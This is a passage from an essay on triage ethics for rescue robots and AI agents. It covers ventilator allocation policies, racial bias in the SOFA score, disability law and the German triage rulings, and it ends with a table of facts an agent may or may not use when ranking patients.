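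In *Innumerate Ethics*, Parfit (1978) answers that David may save himself because he is permitted to favour himself, and that this permission does not extend to bystanders. A man may perhaps save his own arm rather than a stranger's life, but it doesn't follow that a third person, who loses nothing either way, may save the man's arm and let the stranger die. Taurek accepts that the third person may do this, which is a serious objection to his view.

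Parfit also defends adding up suffering across people. A person might reasonably think that having fifty headaches is worse than having one migraine, although no single headache is as bad as the migraine. If "more suffering" makes sense within one life, he argues, it makes sense across fifty lives. He also argues that equality is a reason to count numbers: "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more." He grants that a coin toss has some value because it gives everyone a chance, but thinks that five lives outweigh it. *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities* similarly holds that numbers count, but that a coin toss may still be right between groups of 1,000,000 and 1,000,001.

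Most agents that rank people will belong to a hospital or a city, and Taurek treats shared resources differently. He imagines a Coast Guard captain with the only rescue ship near a volcanic island, where many people are waiting at the north end and a handful at the south. The ship belongs to all the islanders, so the captain must follow a policy they could all have accepted in advance. If nobody knows where they will be when the volcano erupts, everyone has reason to want the ship to go to the larger group. If six people are each equally likely to be the one separated from the other five, that policy gives each a five in six chance of rescue, compared with one in two for a coin toss.

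So a designer of a public rescue robot can usually have it save the larger group, whether Taurek or Parfit is right. The exception is when some people know beforehand that they will be in the minority. Taurek points out that if few people live in the south, they can expect to lose every time, and could fairly demand equal chances, a smaller contribution to the ship, or compensation. Parfit prefers that those who benefit pay the others' share. Residents of a small wing at the far end of a care home might be in the southerners' position, and could reasonably ask for a second robot.

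### Years of life and the worst off

Counting lives treats Ruth's 12 years and Tom's 56 as equal. Persad and colleagues say that if living longer is valuable, saving more years seems valuable too. But they find it unclear whether to save one 20-year-old who would live another 60 years or three 70-year-olds who would each live another 10. Saving the 20-year-old would preserve 30 more years of life but save two fewer people. The main objection to maximising years is that it ignores who receives them. An extra year may matter more to someone who would otherwise die young than to someone who has already lived many.

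That objection leads to helping the worst off, which can mean the sickest or the youngest. The case for the sickest is the "rule of rescue", which holds that people facing imminent death have a special claim on anyone who could save them. Emergency rooms work this way, as Larrey's ambulances did. Persad and colleagues reply that how sick someone is today is an arbitrary basis for choosing when the shortage will last. Giving a liver to the patient closest to death may doom another whose disease is slower but who will be just as sick next year. Two of their critics, Kerstein and Bognar, support treating the sickest first, according to *Standing By Our Principles* (Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel, 2010).

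The objection has much less force when the shortage is temporary, as Persad and colleagues concede. In a waiting room, treating the sickest first does little harm to the less sick patient, who will see a doctor an hour later. But if the hospital has only one ventilator, treating Tom first will probably lead to one more death, since he has the worst chance of surviving and the other two will die without it.

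The argument for helping the youngest first is that they would die having had the fewest years of life, which everyone wants. Persad and colleagues answer the charge of ageism by pointing out that everyone passes through each stage of life, so a rule that favours 25-year-olds over 65-year-olds gives each person higher priority at 25 than at 65. Someone planning a whole life might well choose more protection early on. But a strict youngest-first rule would rank a two-month-old baby above a 20-year-old. Persad and colleagues think this is wrong, because the 20-year-old has plans under way and has received years of care and education.

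### Lotteries and queues

People with equal moral status have an equal claim to something they cannot share, and a lottery respects this by giving them equal chances. It also stops small differences between people from deciding who lives. Persad and colleagues add that it is quick, hard to corrupt and requires little knowledge of the candidates. But they object that it ignores relevant differences, so it could give an organ to someone who would gain four months rather than someone who would gain 40 years. They therefore class lotteries as insufficient but not flawed, and keep them for choices between roughly equal candidates.

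Language models may be poor at recognising when a lottery is appropriate. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) asked models to choose between two patients for one kidney. The models rarely expressed indecision, even when offered a coin flip, while people were more willing to leave the choice open. Across 14 cases, people went against the majority choice in 17% of answers, and the models in 0.2% to 6%. The second comparison is weaker evidence, because it compares disagreement among many people with the consistency of one model answering 60 times. The study also used models that are now old, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Training on a few human decisions made the models more willing to express indecision. A simpler remedy is to write the tie rule into ordinary code, which can draw a random number and record it.

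First come, first served looks random, and the American Thoracic Society has defended it as a "natural lottery" for intensive care beds. It also spares doctors from taking a machine away from someone already using it. Persad and colleagues nevertheless call it flawed in practice. People arrive sooner if they are well informed, can travel quickly, and can queue without losing pay or leaving children alone. Nadia arrived first because she was already at work in the hospital.

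The order in which a robot finds people at a disaster scene might be closer to a real lottery, but only if its route has nothing to do with who they are. A drone that always starts from the main road will favour people who were able to reach that road.

### People who can help others

The argument for giving Nadia the ventilator because she is a nurse is that saving her could save her future patients. The priority is for their sake and need not imply that her life is worth more. Persad and colleagues accept this argument only in some public health emergencies, and only for people who are indispensable. As a warning, they cite Seattle in the 1960s, where committees allocated scarce dialysis machines partly by social worth, favouring parents and churchgoers.

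The best objection is that health workers who fall ill in a pandemic are unlikely to recover in time to help with it. Piscitello, Kapania and colleagues (2020) report that some people make this argument, in *Variation in Ventilator Allocation Guidelines by US State During the Coronavirus*. A defender can reply that priority also reassures the workers who are still on duty, or appeal to reciprocity, the idea that people who took risks for others are owed something in return. The original argument for priority may be stronger at a disaster scene. If two minutes spent on a medic's dislocated finger would let her treat ten casualties, helping her first could save lives within the hour.

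### The complete lives system

Since no single principle covers everything that matters, Persad and colleagues combine five into the complete lives system. It gives most weight to people who have not yet lived a full life and could do so with help. Priority is highest between the ages of about 15 and 40 and declines for younger and older people. The system also considers the number of lives that can be saved and each patient's prognosis, so a young patient who is unlikely to survive does not automatically get priority. A lottery decides between roughly equal candidates, and usefulness to others counts only in a public health emergency. The system excludes two principles, treating the sickest first and treating people in order of arrival.

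The system does not determine who should get the ventilator. Tom is in the favoured age range but has a poor chance, Nadia is slightly above that range but has a better chance, and Ruth has the best chance but the fewest years to gain. Persad and colleagues acknowledge that the system is a framework, not an algorithm, and they prefer balancing the principles to ranking them strictly. A committee can do that case by case, but for a program someone has to set the weights beforehand.

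### How pandemic policies combined the principles

Hospitals had to choose such weights when they planned for a shortage of ventilators in the COVID-19 pandemic. The University of Pittsburgh's *Allocation of Scarce Critical Care Resources during a Public Health Emergency* (2021) is a model policy that turns them into points, with lower totals ranking higher:

- A patient gets 1 to 4 points for their risk of dying in hospital, from 1 point for a risk below 25% to 4 points for a risk above 75%.
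- A patient whom doctors expect to die within a year from an end-stage condition gets 4 more.
- Frontline essential workers lose 1 point, and so do residents of highly disadvantaged neighbourhoods.
- If two patients tie and their ages differ significantly, the younger one goes first. If their ages are similar, a lottery decides.

Ruth scores 1. Nadia scores 2 for her prognosis but loses a point because she is a nurse, which also leaves her with 1. Tom scores 3. Nadia gets the ventilator because she is younger than Ruth, although Ruth is more likely to survive.

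The points for prognosis are meant to save lives, but the policy considers length of life only up to one year. It ranks a patient who would live for three more years equally with one who would live for 30, partly to avoid penalising people with life-shortening disabilities. The point for essential workers is based on reciprocity, so it covers grocery clerks and bus drivers and does not depend on whether they recover in time to be useful.

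The document gives the range of totals as 1 to 8, but an essential worker with the best prognosis who lives in a disadvantaged neighbourhood gets −1, so a programmer would have to decide how to handle totals below 1. If the program raised them all to 1, the people with the best prognoses would get no benefit from either deduction.

The New York State Task Force on Life and the Law's *Ventilator Allocation Guidelines* (2015) are simpler. They sort patients into three tiers by SOFA (Sequential Organ Failure Assessment) score, which runs from 0 to 24 and measures how badly six organ systems are failing. A lottery then chooses among patients in the same tier.

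Other states combined the principles differently. Piscitello and colleagues found ventilator guidelines for adults in 26 states. Fifteen used the SOFA score, and 11 excluded some patients altogether, such as those with metastatic cancer or severe dementia. To break ties, six states turned first to age, five allowed first come, first served, and two favoured health workers or other key workers. A patient with a SOFA score of 6 who was likely to die within a year from another illness would have had intermediate priority in Pennsylvania and high priority in neighbouring New York. States that used the same score also set different cutoffs. According to *Winning the Lottery*, which compared six American protocols, Maryland's counted a prognosis as poor when the SOFA score was above 14, and New York's when it was above 11.

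Herington, Shand and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating ethical tradeoffs in crisis standards of care*, estimated how much these choices matter. They took the records of 3,707 admissions in which a patient needed a ventilator, from hospitals around Rochester, New York, and simulated a shortage with one ventilator for every two patients. They assumed that everyone who went without would die. A lottery saved about 363 patients in every 1,000. The other rules saved more:

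| Rule | Extra lives saved per 1,000 patients, compared with a lottery |
|---|---|
| Youngest first, in ten-year age bands | 29 |
| Colorado (SOFA, other illnesses and age) | 26 |
| SOFA score alone | 17 |
| New York (three SOFA tiers) | 13 |
| Maryland (SOFA and severe other illness) | 8.5 |

New York's gain was small because 86% of patients in these records were in its top tier, so a lottery would have decided about three in four random pairs.

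Ranking by age also saved the most years of life, about 3,400 per 1,000 patients, compared with about 420 under the New York and Maryland rules. The conflict between saving lives and saving years that separates Ruth from Nadia hardly appeared in this population, because younger patients were also more likely to survive. It could reappear in an emergency that endangers the young as much as the old. None of the rules came close to the 500 survivors that perfect foresight could have achieved with 500 ventilators. An agent might therefore save more lives by predicting better than by choosing better among these principles.

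### Taking a device from one patient for another

*Simulating crisis triage* (Walsh, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes front-end triage, which determines who gets a ventilator, from back-end triage, which determines who keeps it. Of the 26 states, 22 discussed taking a ventilator from one patient to give it to another. The justification combines the aim of saving the most lives with a more contested claim, that withdrawing a treatment is morally equivalent to never starting it. Someone who rejects that claim can say that a patient on a ventilator already depends on it, and that removing it feels much more like killing than failing to rescue. A defender can answer that without withdrawal, the ventilator stays with whoever fell ill first, which brings back first come, first served.

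The University of Pittsburgh's policy takes a middle course by giving some protection to patients already on a ventilator. Each patient gets a trial period, whose length depends on how the disease usually develops, and a triage team reassesses them at intervals. A patient who is improving keeps the ventilator until the next assessment, even if a newcomer has a better score. If others are waiting, a patient who is getting substantially worse loses the ventilator and receives care for their symptoms. A massive stroke or a similar collapse can end the trial early. Colorado allowed withdrawal only after 14 to 21 days.

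Under the Pittsburgh policy, patients who arrive with their own long-term ventilators keep them. The doctors treating a patient do not make the triage decision, and families can appeal a withdrawal to an independent committee. Appeals against a first allocation can only be about a mistake in the score or the tiebreak, because there is no time for a broader review.

Evidence on how often to reassess is still missing. Herington and colleagues left reassessment out of their simulation. Walsh and colleagues have built a simulation that includes reassessment, using 2,365 patients from New York City's first wave, but have published only the method so far.

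Robots face a similar choice whenever someone interrupts them. The mall robot guiding Alice had to decide whether to leave her for Bob. A robot that recalculated its priorities with every new arrival could abandon one person after another and finish helping nobody. A rule modelled on the trial period would keep the robot with each person until that person is safe, has had a fixed amount of time, or can no longer benefit. Staying matters most when the robot is pressing on a wound, because leaving could do more harm than never having started.

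The law on such decisions can change. In an order published in November 2025, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court voided the federal rule on allocating life-sustaining care, according to the Library of Congress in *Germany* (2025). Heuking's *Federal Constitutional Court overturns triage regulation of the Infection Protection Act* (2025) explains that the court did not rule out limits on doctors' choices, but found that the federal government lacked the power to impose these. An agent with the voided rule built in would need an update.

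### Which principles an agent can apply in seconds

The Pittsburgh policy allows 90 minutes for a first assessment, and patients can have temporary breathing support in the meantime. An agent at a disaster scene may have less than one minute for each person and no access to records.

| Principle | What the agent must know | Usable in seconds? |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery | Who is eligible | Yes |
| First come, first served | Who arrived or asked first | Yes, if it kept a record |
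| Most lives, by counting | How many people are in each place | Yes |
| Most lives, by prognosis | Each person's chance with help, and how long that help will take | Only roughly |
| Sickest first | How soon each person will die without help | Only roughly |
| Youngest first | Age | Only for large differences |
| Most years of life | Prognosis, age and other illnesses | No |
| Those who can help others | Occupation, and how soon they could work again | Rarely |

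Rough estimates are sometimes enough. An agent can send a boat to the roof with five people rather than the roof with one, and can tell a child from a pensioner. It cannot calculate a SOFA score, which depends on blood tests, or learn that a casualty has an end-stage disease. A uniform may show that someone is a medic, but not whether she will be fit to work. If the agent guesses at these facts, its rankings will be more precise than its information supports.

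At the scene, a reasonable default is to save as many people as possible, using a rough estimate of each person's chances, and to draw lots between people whose chances the agent cannot tell apart. That estimate might be enough to choose between the two men triaged as red. The man with the groin wound is still bleeding through the packing, so he will probably die soon without surgery, but he could well survive with it. The agent cannot tell how badly the other man's brain is injured, however. If both men had the same groin wound, drawing lots would be better than taking the one the robot happened to reach first.

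## Deciding which facts about a person may count

Drawing lots between two men with the same groin wound is fair only if nothing else about them should affect the choice. But one man may be 25 and the other 70. One may use a wheelchair, or come from a district where few people have a regular doctor. An agent with a camera and access to medical records could learn this within seconds, so its designer has to decide which facts it may use.

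### Whether need can be separated from identity

A doctor can explain why a patient with too little oxygen in her blood needs help quickly without mentioning her race, sex, age, disability or social status. It is much harder to find measurements of need that do not vary with these traits. An identity proxy is a fact, such as a postcode or a long-standing illness, that is not itself one of these traits but tends to vary with one. An agent can ignore a postcode without misjudging anyone's injuries, but if it ignored kidney results because kidney disease is more common among Black Americans, it would miss kidney failure.

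Many doctors would let the agent use only physiology and would hide patients' identities from it. In the Declaration of Geneva, a modern version of the Hippocratic oath, doctors pledge not to let disability come between them and their duty to a patient. An agent cannot act on a prejudice about a fact it never receives. The audit of Californian emergency departments gives this view some support, because nurses who could see their patients ranked Black patients too low more often than they did White patients.

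Others answer that physiology already reflects past disadvantage. *Accuracy of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score for In-Hospital Mortality* (Miller, Han and colleagues, 2021) cites research that links long-term hardship to changes in stress hormones and the immune system. If hardship has damaged a patient's kidneys, an agent that looks only at the kidneys will rank the patient lower because of that hardship. Correcting for this requires knowing which patients have suffered hardship.

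People who treat identity as evidence start from the aim of saving lives. Age helps predict who will survive many illnesses, so an agent that ignores it will make worse predictions and may save fewer people. On this view, a fact about a patient's identity may count when it improves the estimate of that patient's chance of survival, but never as a sign of how much the patient's life is worth.

Disability organisations and Germany's Federal Constitutional Court would have doctors consider only how likely a patient is to survive the present emergency. They object to considering how long the patient would live afterwards, because that would regularly put people with life-shortening disabilities last.

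### How SOFA scores a damaged kidney

The SOFA score gives 0 to 4 points for each organ system. The kidney points depend mainly on the blood level of creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove. In the original version of the score, a level below 1.2 milligrams per decilitre gets 0 points, 1.2 to 1.9 gets 1, 2.0 to 3.4 gets 2, 3.5 to 4.9 gets 3, and 5.0 or more gets 4. How long the creatinine has been at that level does not affect the points.

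Imagine two women of the same age, Irene and Marta, who arrive with equally severe pneumonia. Each gets 3 points for her lungs and 1 for her blood pressure. Marta's kidneys are healthy, so her total is 4. Irene has had stable kidney disease for ten years, with a creatinine level of about 2.5, so her total is 6. Miller and colleagues give the priority bands of three influential American policies, which would treat Irene differently:

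| Where the policy was developed | Highest band | Next band | Irene's band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania | 0 to 5 | 6 to 8 | Next |
| New York | 0 to 7 | 8 to 11 | Highest |
| Maryland | 0 to 8 | 9 to 11 | Highest |

If a hospital using the Pennsylvania bands had enough ventilators only for its highest band, Marta would get one and Irene would not, although Irene's kidneys are no worse than they were last year.

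Kidney disease may make pneumonia more dangerous, in which case Irene should get some points. But she gets the same 2 points as someone whose kidneys started to fail yesterday, and the two may face quite different risks. One remedy is to score the change from a patient's usual level. This requires an old test result, however, and people who rarely see a doctor are the least likely to have one.

SOFA can penalise a disability in the same way. Its points for the brain come from the Glasgow Coma Scale, which rates a fully alert person at 15. Speech accounts for up to 5 of these points, and a person who makes no sound gets 1. A man with cerebral palsy who never speaks would therefore rate 11 on an ordinary day, which SOFA converts into 2 points for brain failure. According to the Bazelon Center (2021), an American disability rights group, Arizona's crisis plan requires hospitals to make reasonable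 modifications to a version of SOFA for people with disabilities. An agent can only make such a modification if it knows about the disability, so hiding this man's identity from it completely would harm him.

### How well SOFA predicts death by race

Miller and colleagues examined 111,885 intensive care stays by Black and White patients at 118 American hospitals. The records listed kidney disease for 20.4% of the stays by Black patients and 11.9% of the stays by White patients, but the median total score was 4 in both groups. Under the Pennsylvania bands, 66.9% of Black patients and 68.0% of White patients were in the highest band, so comparing only these shares would show almost no disparity.

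However, Black patients in the highest Pennsylvania band died less often than White patients (2.7%, compared with 3.8%). The gaps in the New York and Maryland bands were the same size. So on average, the Black patients in these bands were in less danger than the White patients ranked with them by the score. Part of the error came from the kidney points, because Black patients had 9% lower odds of dying than White patients with the same kidney score. The error in the blood clotting points went in the opposite direction. Black patients also died less often in the second Pennsylvania band (10.9%, compared with 12.4% of White patients), but there was no reliable difference in deaths in the other middle bands.

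To measure the effect on rankings, the researchers raised the cutoffs for Black patients by 2 points, the amount needed to make those who qualified for help as likely to die as the White patients who qualified. By that standard, in a severe shortage, when only the highest band gets help, the Pennsylvania bands would wrongly deny priority to 15.6% of Black patients, the New York bands to 9.0%, and the Maryland bands to 6.5%.

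Age may explain some of this. The Black patients were nearly eight years younger on average, and SOFA does not include age. When Miller and colleagues adjusted for age, other illnesses and diagnosis, the racial difference shrank but did not disappear. The score was also inaccurate in other large studies. *The Impact of Black Race on Pneumonia Severity Scoring Systems* cites a study of 166,751 intensive care patients in which SOFA and two similar scores predicted too many deaths among both Black and Hispanic patients.

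The evidence from the pandemic is less clear. *Racial disparities in the SOFA score among patients hospitalized with COVID-19* covers 2,320 patients in the Yale New Haven hospitals. Black patients were more likely than White patients to score 6 or more, while Hispanic patients were not. A higher score is correct if the patient is sicker. But Miller and colleagues cite early reports that Black and White patients hospitalized with COVID-19 survived at equal rates, which would suggest that some of the extra points did not reflect worse illness.

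The 2-point allowance would make a poor rule. It would return Irene to the highest Pennsylvania band if she is Black but not if she is White, even though her kidneys would be exactly the same. It would also help a Black patient whose 6 points came from her lungs and blood pressure rather than her kidneys. American laboratories once made a similar adjustment, multiplying their estimates of kidney function by about 1.16 for Black patients. This made those patients' kidneys look healthier and could delay a transplant, and in 2021 kidney specialists recommended dropping it.

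Miller and colleagues used the allowance to show the size of the problem, and they call for better scores. Those may take years, and patients in the next shortage will face the old ones, which is a fair argument for correcting for race now. A correction aimed at the cause, such as Irene's usual creatinine level, still seems more accurate and easier to defend to the patient who loses out. But nobody would have found the error if the hospitals had not recorded race. A designer can hide race from the agent while it ranks people but keep it in the data for checking the results.

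### Age as evidence

Age is the strongest case for using identity as evidence. *Age and Saving Lives in Crisis Standards of Care* compared SOFA alone with a score that combined SOFA and age. Among the patients used to test the combined score, 8.9% of Hispanic patients died, while SOFA alone had predicted 13.2% and the combined score 11.9%. Among Black patients, 12.0% died, while SOFA alone had predicted 13.6% and the combined score 13.4%. Using one fact about identity, such as age, can therefore reduce prediction errors for people who share another, such as ethnicity, but here most of the error remained.

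Age is also a more useful predictor for some diseases than for others. *SOFA score performs worse than age for predicting mortality* found that age alone predicted deaths from COVID-19 better than SOFA did. In a general population of intensive care patients, SOFA was better. Only 33% of the study's COVID-19 patients with a SOFA score of 6 or more died, although many crisis plans used that threshold to identify people unlikely to survive. An agent that used either measure unchanged in a new epidemic could be badly wrong about who is likely to survive.

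Even when age is used as "evidence about this individual", counting it involves treating someone partly as a member of a group, because every estimate of a patient's chances comes from what happened to similar patients. The practical difference is whether other facts can outweigh age. An agent that combines age with blood pressure and lung function can rank a fit 80-year-old above a very sick 60-year-old, which an agent with an age cutoff of 75 cannot do.

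Someone who accepts age on these grounds needs a reason to reject race, which might also improve some predictions. One reason is that ageing itself weakens the heart and lungs, whereas race mostly stands in for other things, such as kidney disease or poor access to care, which an agent can often measure directly. Where it cannot, a prediction based on race might help Black patients in one hospital's data and harm them in another's.

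### Spending and hospital visits as substitutes for need

Hiding identity does not help if the agent is measuring the wrong thing. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a commercial program that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as help from dedicated nurses. The program did not use race as an input. It ranked patients by the predicted cost of their care, on the assumption that sicker people cost more.

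The cost predictions were about equally accurate for Black and White patients, but the health system spent less on Black patients than on White patients who were just as ill, partly because Black patients had less access to care. As a result, Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. At the score that triggered automatic referral, they had about 26% more chronic illnesses than White patients. Removing the disparity would have raised Black patients' share of these referrals from 17.7% to 46.5%. When the researchers replaced predicted cost with a measure that combined health and cost, the disparity fell by 84%, and this change did not require the program to know anyone's race.

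Housing services have faced a similar problem. For years, American communities ranked homeless people for housing with a questionnaire called the VI-SPDAT (Vulnerability Index – Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool). It gives points for things like time spent homeless, illness and exposure to violence, and people with higher totals get more intensive help. Its second version gives one point to anyone who has had at least four contacts in six months with emergency services, such as ambulances, hospitals, crisis lines or the police. Someone who is just as ill but avoids these services doesn't get that point. The questionnaire also relies on people telling an interviewer about drug use or abuse, so those who distrust the interviewer may score too low.

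Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) describe the VI-SPDAT as "now-disfavored" in *Can LLMs Rank?* and note that research has found racial bias and weak predictive power in standardised tools of this kind. They also point to a conflict that rewording the questions would not remove. Policies often require caseworkers to house the most vulnerable people first, but caseworkers are evaluated on outcomes that favour housing whoever would benefit most. A questionnaire about vulnerability measures how badly off someone is and may reveal little about how much they would benefit from housing.

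Both cases suggest a check that a designer could apply to each number the agent uses: whether one of two people in equal need could get a lower value because they had received less help in the past. Spending and hospital visits fail this check, while blood pressure mostly passes.

### Age and disability in American civil rights cases

During the pandemic, American disability groups argued that many states' plans for rationing care were illegal. Disability Scoop's *States Pressured To Remove Disability Bias From Medical Care Guidelines* reports complaints against nearly a dozen states. The complaints went to the Office for Civil Rights at the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which negotiated changes with one state after another.

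The first case, resolved in April 2020, involved Alabama. HHS objected to ventilator criteria from 2010 that hospitals could have used to rule out older people by a strict age cutoff, without examining them, according to its *OCR Reaches Early Case Resolution With Alabama* (2020). Alabama had published new guidelines that February, but some state web pages still carried the old criteria, which the state then removed. In such cases, HHS enforces laws that include the Age Discrimination Act of 1975 and Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act, which bans disability discrimination in programmes that receive federal money. Eight days after the Alabama resolution, Pennsylvania settled a complaint by revising its guidelines, according to HHS's *OCR Resolves Civil Rights Complaint Against Pennsylvania* (2020).

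The later settlements were more detailed. Tennessee agreed that doctors should not lower a patient's priority for needing more equipment or longer treatment because of age or disability. Utah removed long-term life expectancy from its plan and required an individual assessment of each patient. The Arc, a disability organisation, called the Utah settlement a national precedent because it dealt with provisions common in other states' plans. Arizona went furthest in 2021, allowing decisions based only on short-term survival. The Bazelon Center argues that longer-term predictions are speculative and invite stereotypes about the lives of old and disabled people.

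Under this approach, age may inform a clinical judgement but not replace it. The Network for Public Health Law's *CSC Legal Issues Underlying Key Decisions Regarding Scarce Resources* (2021) explains that the federal guidance favours individual assessments, which can include age among other clinical factors. The University of Pittsburgh's rule of breaking ties in favour of the younger patient would be hard to reconcile with Arizona's wording, because the younger of two tied patients may be no more likely to survive the emergency.

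These settlements were agreements with an agency, so they show which plans federal officials would accept but don't establish what a court would decide. HHS (2022) later confirmed in general guidance that civil rights law applies to state crisis plans. In May 2024 the department went further with a rule under Section 504 that forbids denying treatment because of stereotypes about disability or a belief that a disabled person's life is worth less. Texas and 16 other states challenged the rule in court that September, so anyone deploying an agent in the United States should check its current status.

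### The German triage rulings

Germany reached a similar standard through its highest court. In 2020 a group of people, most with severe disabilities, complained that no law protected them if intensive care ran short. Doctors relied on guidelines from DIVI, the country's intensive care association, and the complainants feared that doctors would count their impairments as additional illnesses or signs of frailty. According to DW, DIVI replied that such factors would matter only if they made a patient less likely to survive COVID-19.

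The Federal Constitutional Court's *Risks of disadvantages for persons with disabilities in triage situations* (2021) accepts that criterion. The court held that comparing patients' chances of surviving the acute illness "does not rely on appraising the worth of a human life". But it found that the guidelines did not make clear enough that only this chance should count, and it was particularly concerned about frailty. The guidelines referred to a scale designed for other purposes, and someone who needs daily help because of a disability can easily get a high frailty rating without being any less likely to survive pneumonia.

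The guidelines expressly rejected discrimination, but the court said that good wording is not enough when doctors must decide quickly. Experts had told it that medical staff often misjudge disabled people's quality of life and get little training on their needs. The court therefore ordered parliament to act and left it free to choose how.

Parliament responded in 2022 with section 5c of the Infection Protection Act. According to the Library of Congress, the section allowed doctors to consider only a patient's current and short-term chances of survival, and required them to disregard disability, age and frailty. Two experienced doctors had to examine the patients independently and agree. The section also forbade taking treatment from one patient to give it to another.

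A group of doctors challenged the law, and in 2025 the court declared it void because only the states could make such rules. Bremen's medical chamber (Ärztekammer Bremen) welcomed the ruling in *Ärztliche Therapiefreiheit hat einen hohen Stellenwert* (2025) as a defence of doctors' freedom to choose treatments. Disability organisations replied that this freedom must give way to the right to life and to protection from discrimination. The ruling did not settle that dispute, and it left the duty from 2021 in force.

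Germany therefore has a constitutional duty but so far no law that fulfils it. The Gesundheitsministerkonferenz's *Öffentliche Ergebnisniederschrift* (2026) records that the health ministers of the German states agreed in June 2026 that a law was necessary. They commissioned a legal opinion on whether the states could pass it themselves and asked for draft wording. Berlin's government had earlier told the city's parliament, the Abgeordnetenhaus von Berlin, that it would help with a draft for all the states.

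The most detailed proposal comes from the Deutscher Behindertenrat, an umbrella group of disability organisations. Its *Positionspapier des Deutschen Behindertenrats zur Umsetzung der Triage-Beschlüsse des Bundesverfassungsgerichts* (April 2026) would count a patient's other illnesses only if they directly affect the chance of surviving intensive care. It would exclude life expectancy, age, quality of life and frailty-scale ratings. It would also forbid doctors to compare the chances of patients who all have a real prospect of surviving.

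Under that last rule, the hospital with one ventilator would have to draw lots between Ruth, Nadia and Tom, and it would save fewer lives on average than by choosing Ruth. The council's reason is that such comparisons carry a particular risk of discrimination. A doctor who believes that one patient has a 60% chance and another 55% may indeed be relying on a stereotype, but that is a reason to ignore small differences, not one as large as the gap between Ruth's 80% and Tom's 30%.

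"Near-term" also needs a definition before anyone can program it. Suppose two patients are equally likely to survive pneumonia, but one has cancer that will probably kill her in eight months. The German court's criterion treats them equally, but the Pittsburgh policy adds 4 points to the score of the patient with cancer, which almost certainly puts her last. A designer who tells an agent to consider "short-term survival" without giving a time limit leaves the agent to choose between these outcomes.

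### Correcting for disadvantaged neighbourhoods

Even a perfectly accurate score would not answer Miller and colleagues' objection that a system can treat individuals fairly but communities unfairly because some communities will have many more people who need a bed. Several policies try to compensate by considering a person's neighbourhood, which is easier to establish in an emergency than their life history and does not require anyone to record their race.

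The simplest method is to use disadvantage only to break ties. American guidance on allocating COVID-19 vaccines used an index that ranks areas by 15 social factors, including unemployment, and gave preference to people from disadvantaged areas when their priority was otherwise equal. If treatment really is equally likely to save either patient, this method doesn't reduce the expected number of lives saved.

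Deducting points for disadvantage can reduce the number of lives saved. Under the Pittsburgh policy, a patient with a 10% risk of dying gets 1 point and a patient with a 40% risk gets 2. If the second patient lives in a highly disadvantaged area, she loses a point, and if the two are about the same age, a lottery decides between them. The hospital then saves 0.75 lives on average, compared with 0.9 if it had chosen the first patient. The first patient could reasonably object that he did nothing to cause the second patient's disadvantage and should not bear the risk of correcting it. A defender of the policy can reply that risk estimates are rough, and that if a score overstates the danger to people from poor areas, as SOFA does for Black patients, the deduction may partly correct the error. That reply depends on evidence about the particular score, and a designer who has such evidence could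 correct the score instead.

A weighted lottery is a milder way to favor patients from disadvantaged areas, because everyone keeps some chance of treatment. Each patient gets a number of tickets, and those from disadvantaged areas get more. If three patients are waiting for one treatment and one of them has 1.25 tickets while the others have 1 each, he has a 38% chance of getting it and they each have a 31% chance. The University of Pittsburgh's hospitals used a weighted lottery in 2020 to ration remdesivir, an antiviral drug. Like other lotteries, a weighted lottery can pass over the patient who would benefit most, so it fits best where doctors cannot say who that is.

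With reserves, a program sets aside part of the supply for people from disadvantaged areas and ranks patients separately for each part. The order in which the program fills these parts can matter more than it seems. For example, a program might have ten ventilators, three of them reserved, and a priority list with people from disadvantaged areas in places 3, 6, 12, 14 and 17.

- If the program fills the reserved ventilators first, they go to patients 3, 6 and 12. The other seven go to the highest-ranked patients who remain, so three people from disadvantaged areas get a ventilator.
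- If it fills the unreserved ventilators first, patients 3 and 6 get two of them. The reserved ones then go to patients 12, 14 and 17, which makes five.

Without a reserve, the number would have been two. A committee that announced "three reserved ventilators" might not realise it had left this choice to a programmer.

All these methods share the weakness that they benefit wealthy people in poor districts but not poor people in wealthy ones. Supporters accept this because checking each person's income during an emergency would be slow and intrusive. A robot at a disaster scene usually won't have even a person's address. A city could do more by stationing extra ambulances or robots in districts with poor health care, which would shorten the wait there without changing anyone's rank at the scene.

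### Facts to admit and exclude

The list below is a default for an agent that ranks people by urgency and their chance of surviving the present emergency. Local law may be stricter. When the agent uses a fact that needs a reason, it should record the reason with the ranking so that a reviewer can check whether the fact was relevant to the patient's condition.

| Fact | Use | Reason or condition |
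|---|---|---|
| Breathing, pulse, bleeding, alertness | Admit | They show how urgent the condition is; compare them with the person's usual state if the agent knows it |
| Chance of surviving this emergency with help | Admit | State the time limit, and treat small differences as ties |
| Age | With a stated reason | To choose the right normal range for a child, or as one factor in an individual estimate; never as a cutoff |
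| Disability | With a stated reason | To communicate, or to correct a score that mistakes the disability for a new injury; never to lower priority in itself |
| Long-standing illness | With a stated reason | Only if it changes the chance of surviving this emergency |
| Time and equipment needed | With a stated reason | Only for the present injury; do not count extra needs that come from age or disability |
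| Occupation | With a stated reason | Only if the person can soon help others in the same emergency |
| Neighbourhood | With a stated reason | Only if a public body has adopted a weight, tiebreak or reserve |
| Race and ethnicity | Exclude from ranking | Keep them in separate test data to find errors |
| Religion, nationality, income, insurance | Exclude | They are not part of the person's medical condition |
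| Past spending or use of services | Exclude as a measure of need | It also reflects how much help the person could get |
| Long-term life expectancy | Exclude | It can put people with life-shortening disabilities last |
| Quality of life, general frailty ratings | Exclude | Helpers often misjudge them, especially for disabled people |

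## Weighing errors against each other and against time

Even an agent that uses only the right facts will seldom be certain whether someone is in danger. A man with a tight chest may be having a heart attack or have strained a muscle, and the best estimate from his symptoms might be a 12% chance of a heart attack. Whether he should go to hospital depends both on that figure and on how much worse it would be to leave someone with a heart attack at home than to send someone with a strained muscle to the emergency department.

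### From a cost ratio to a threshold

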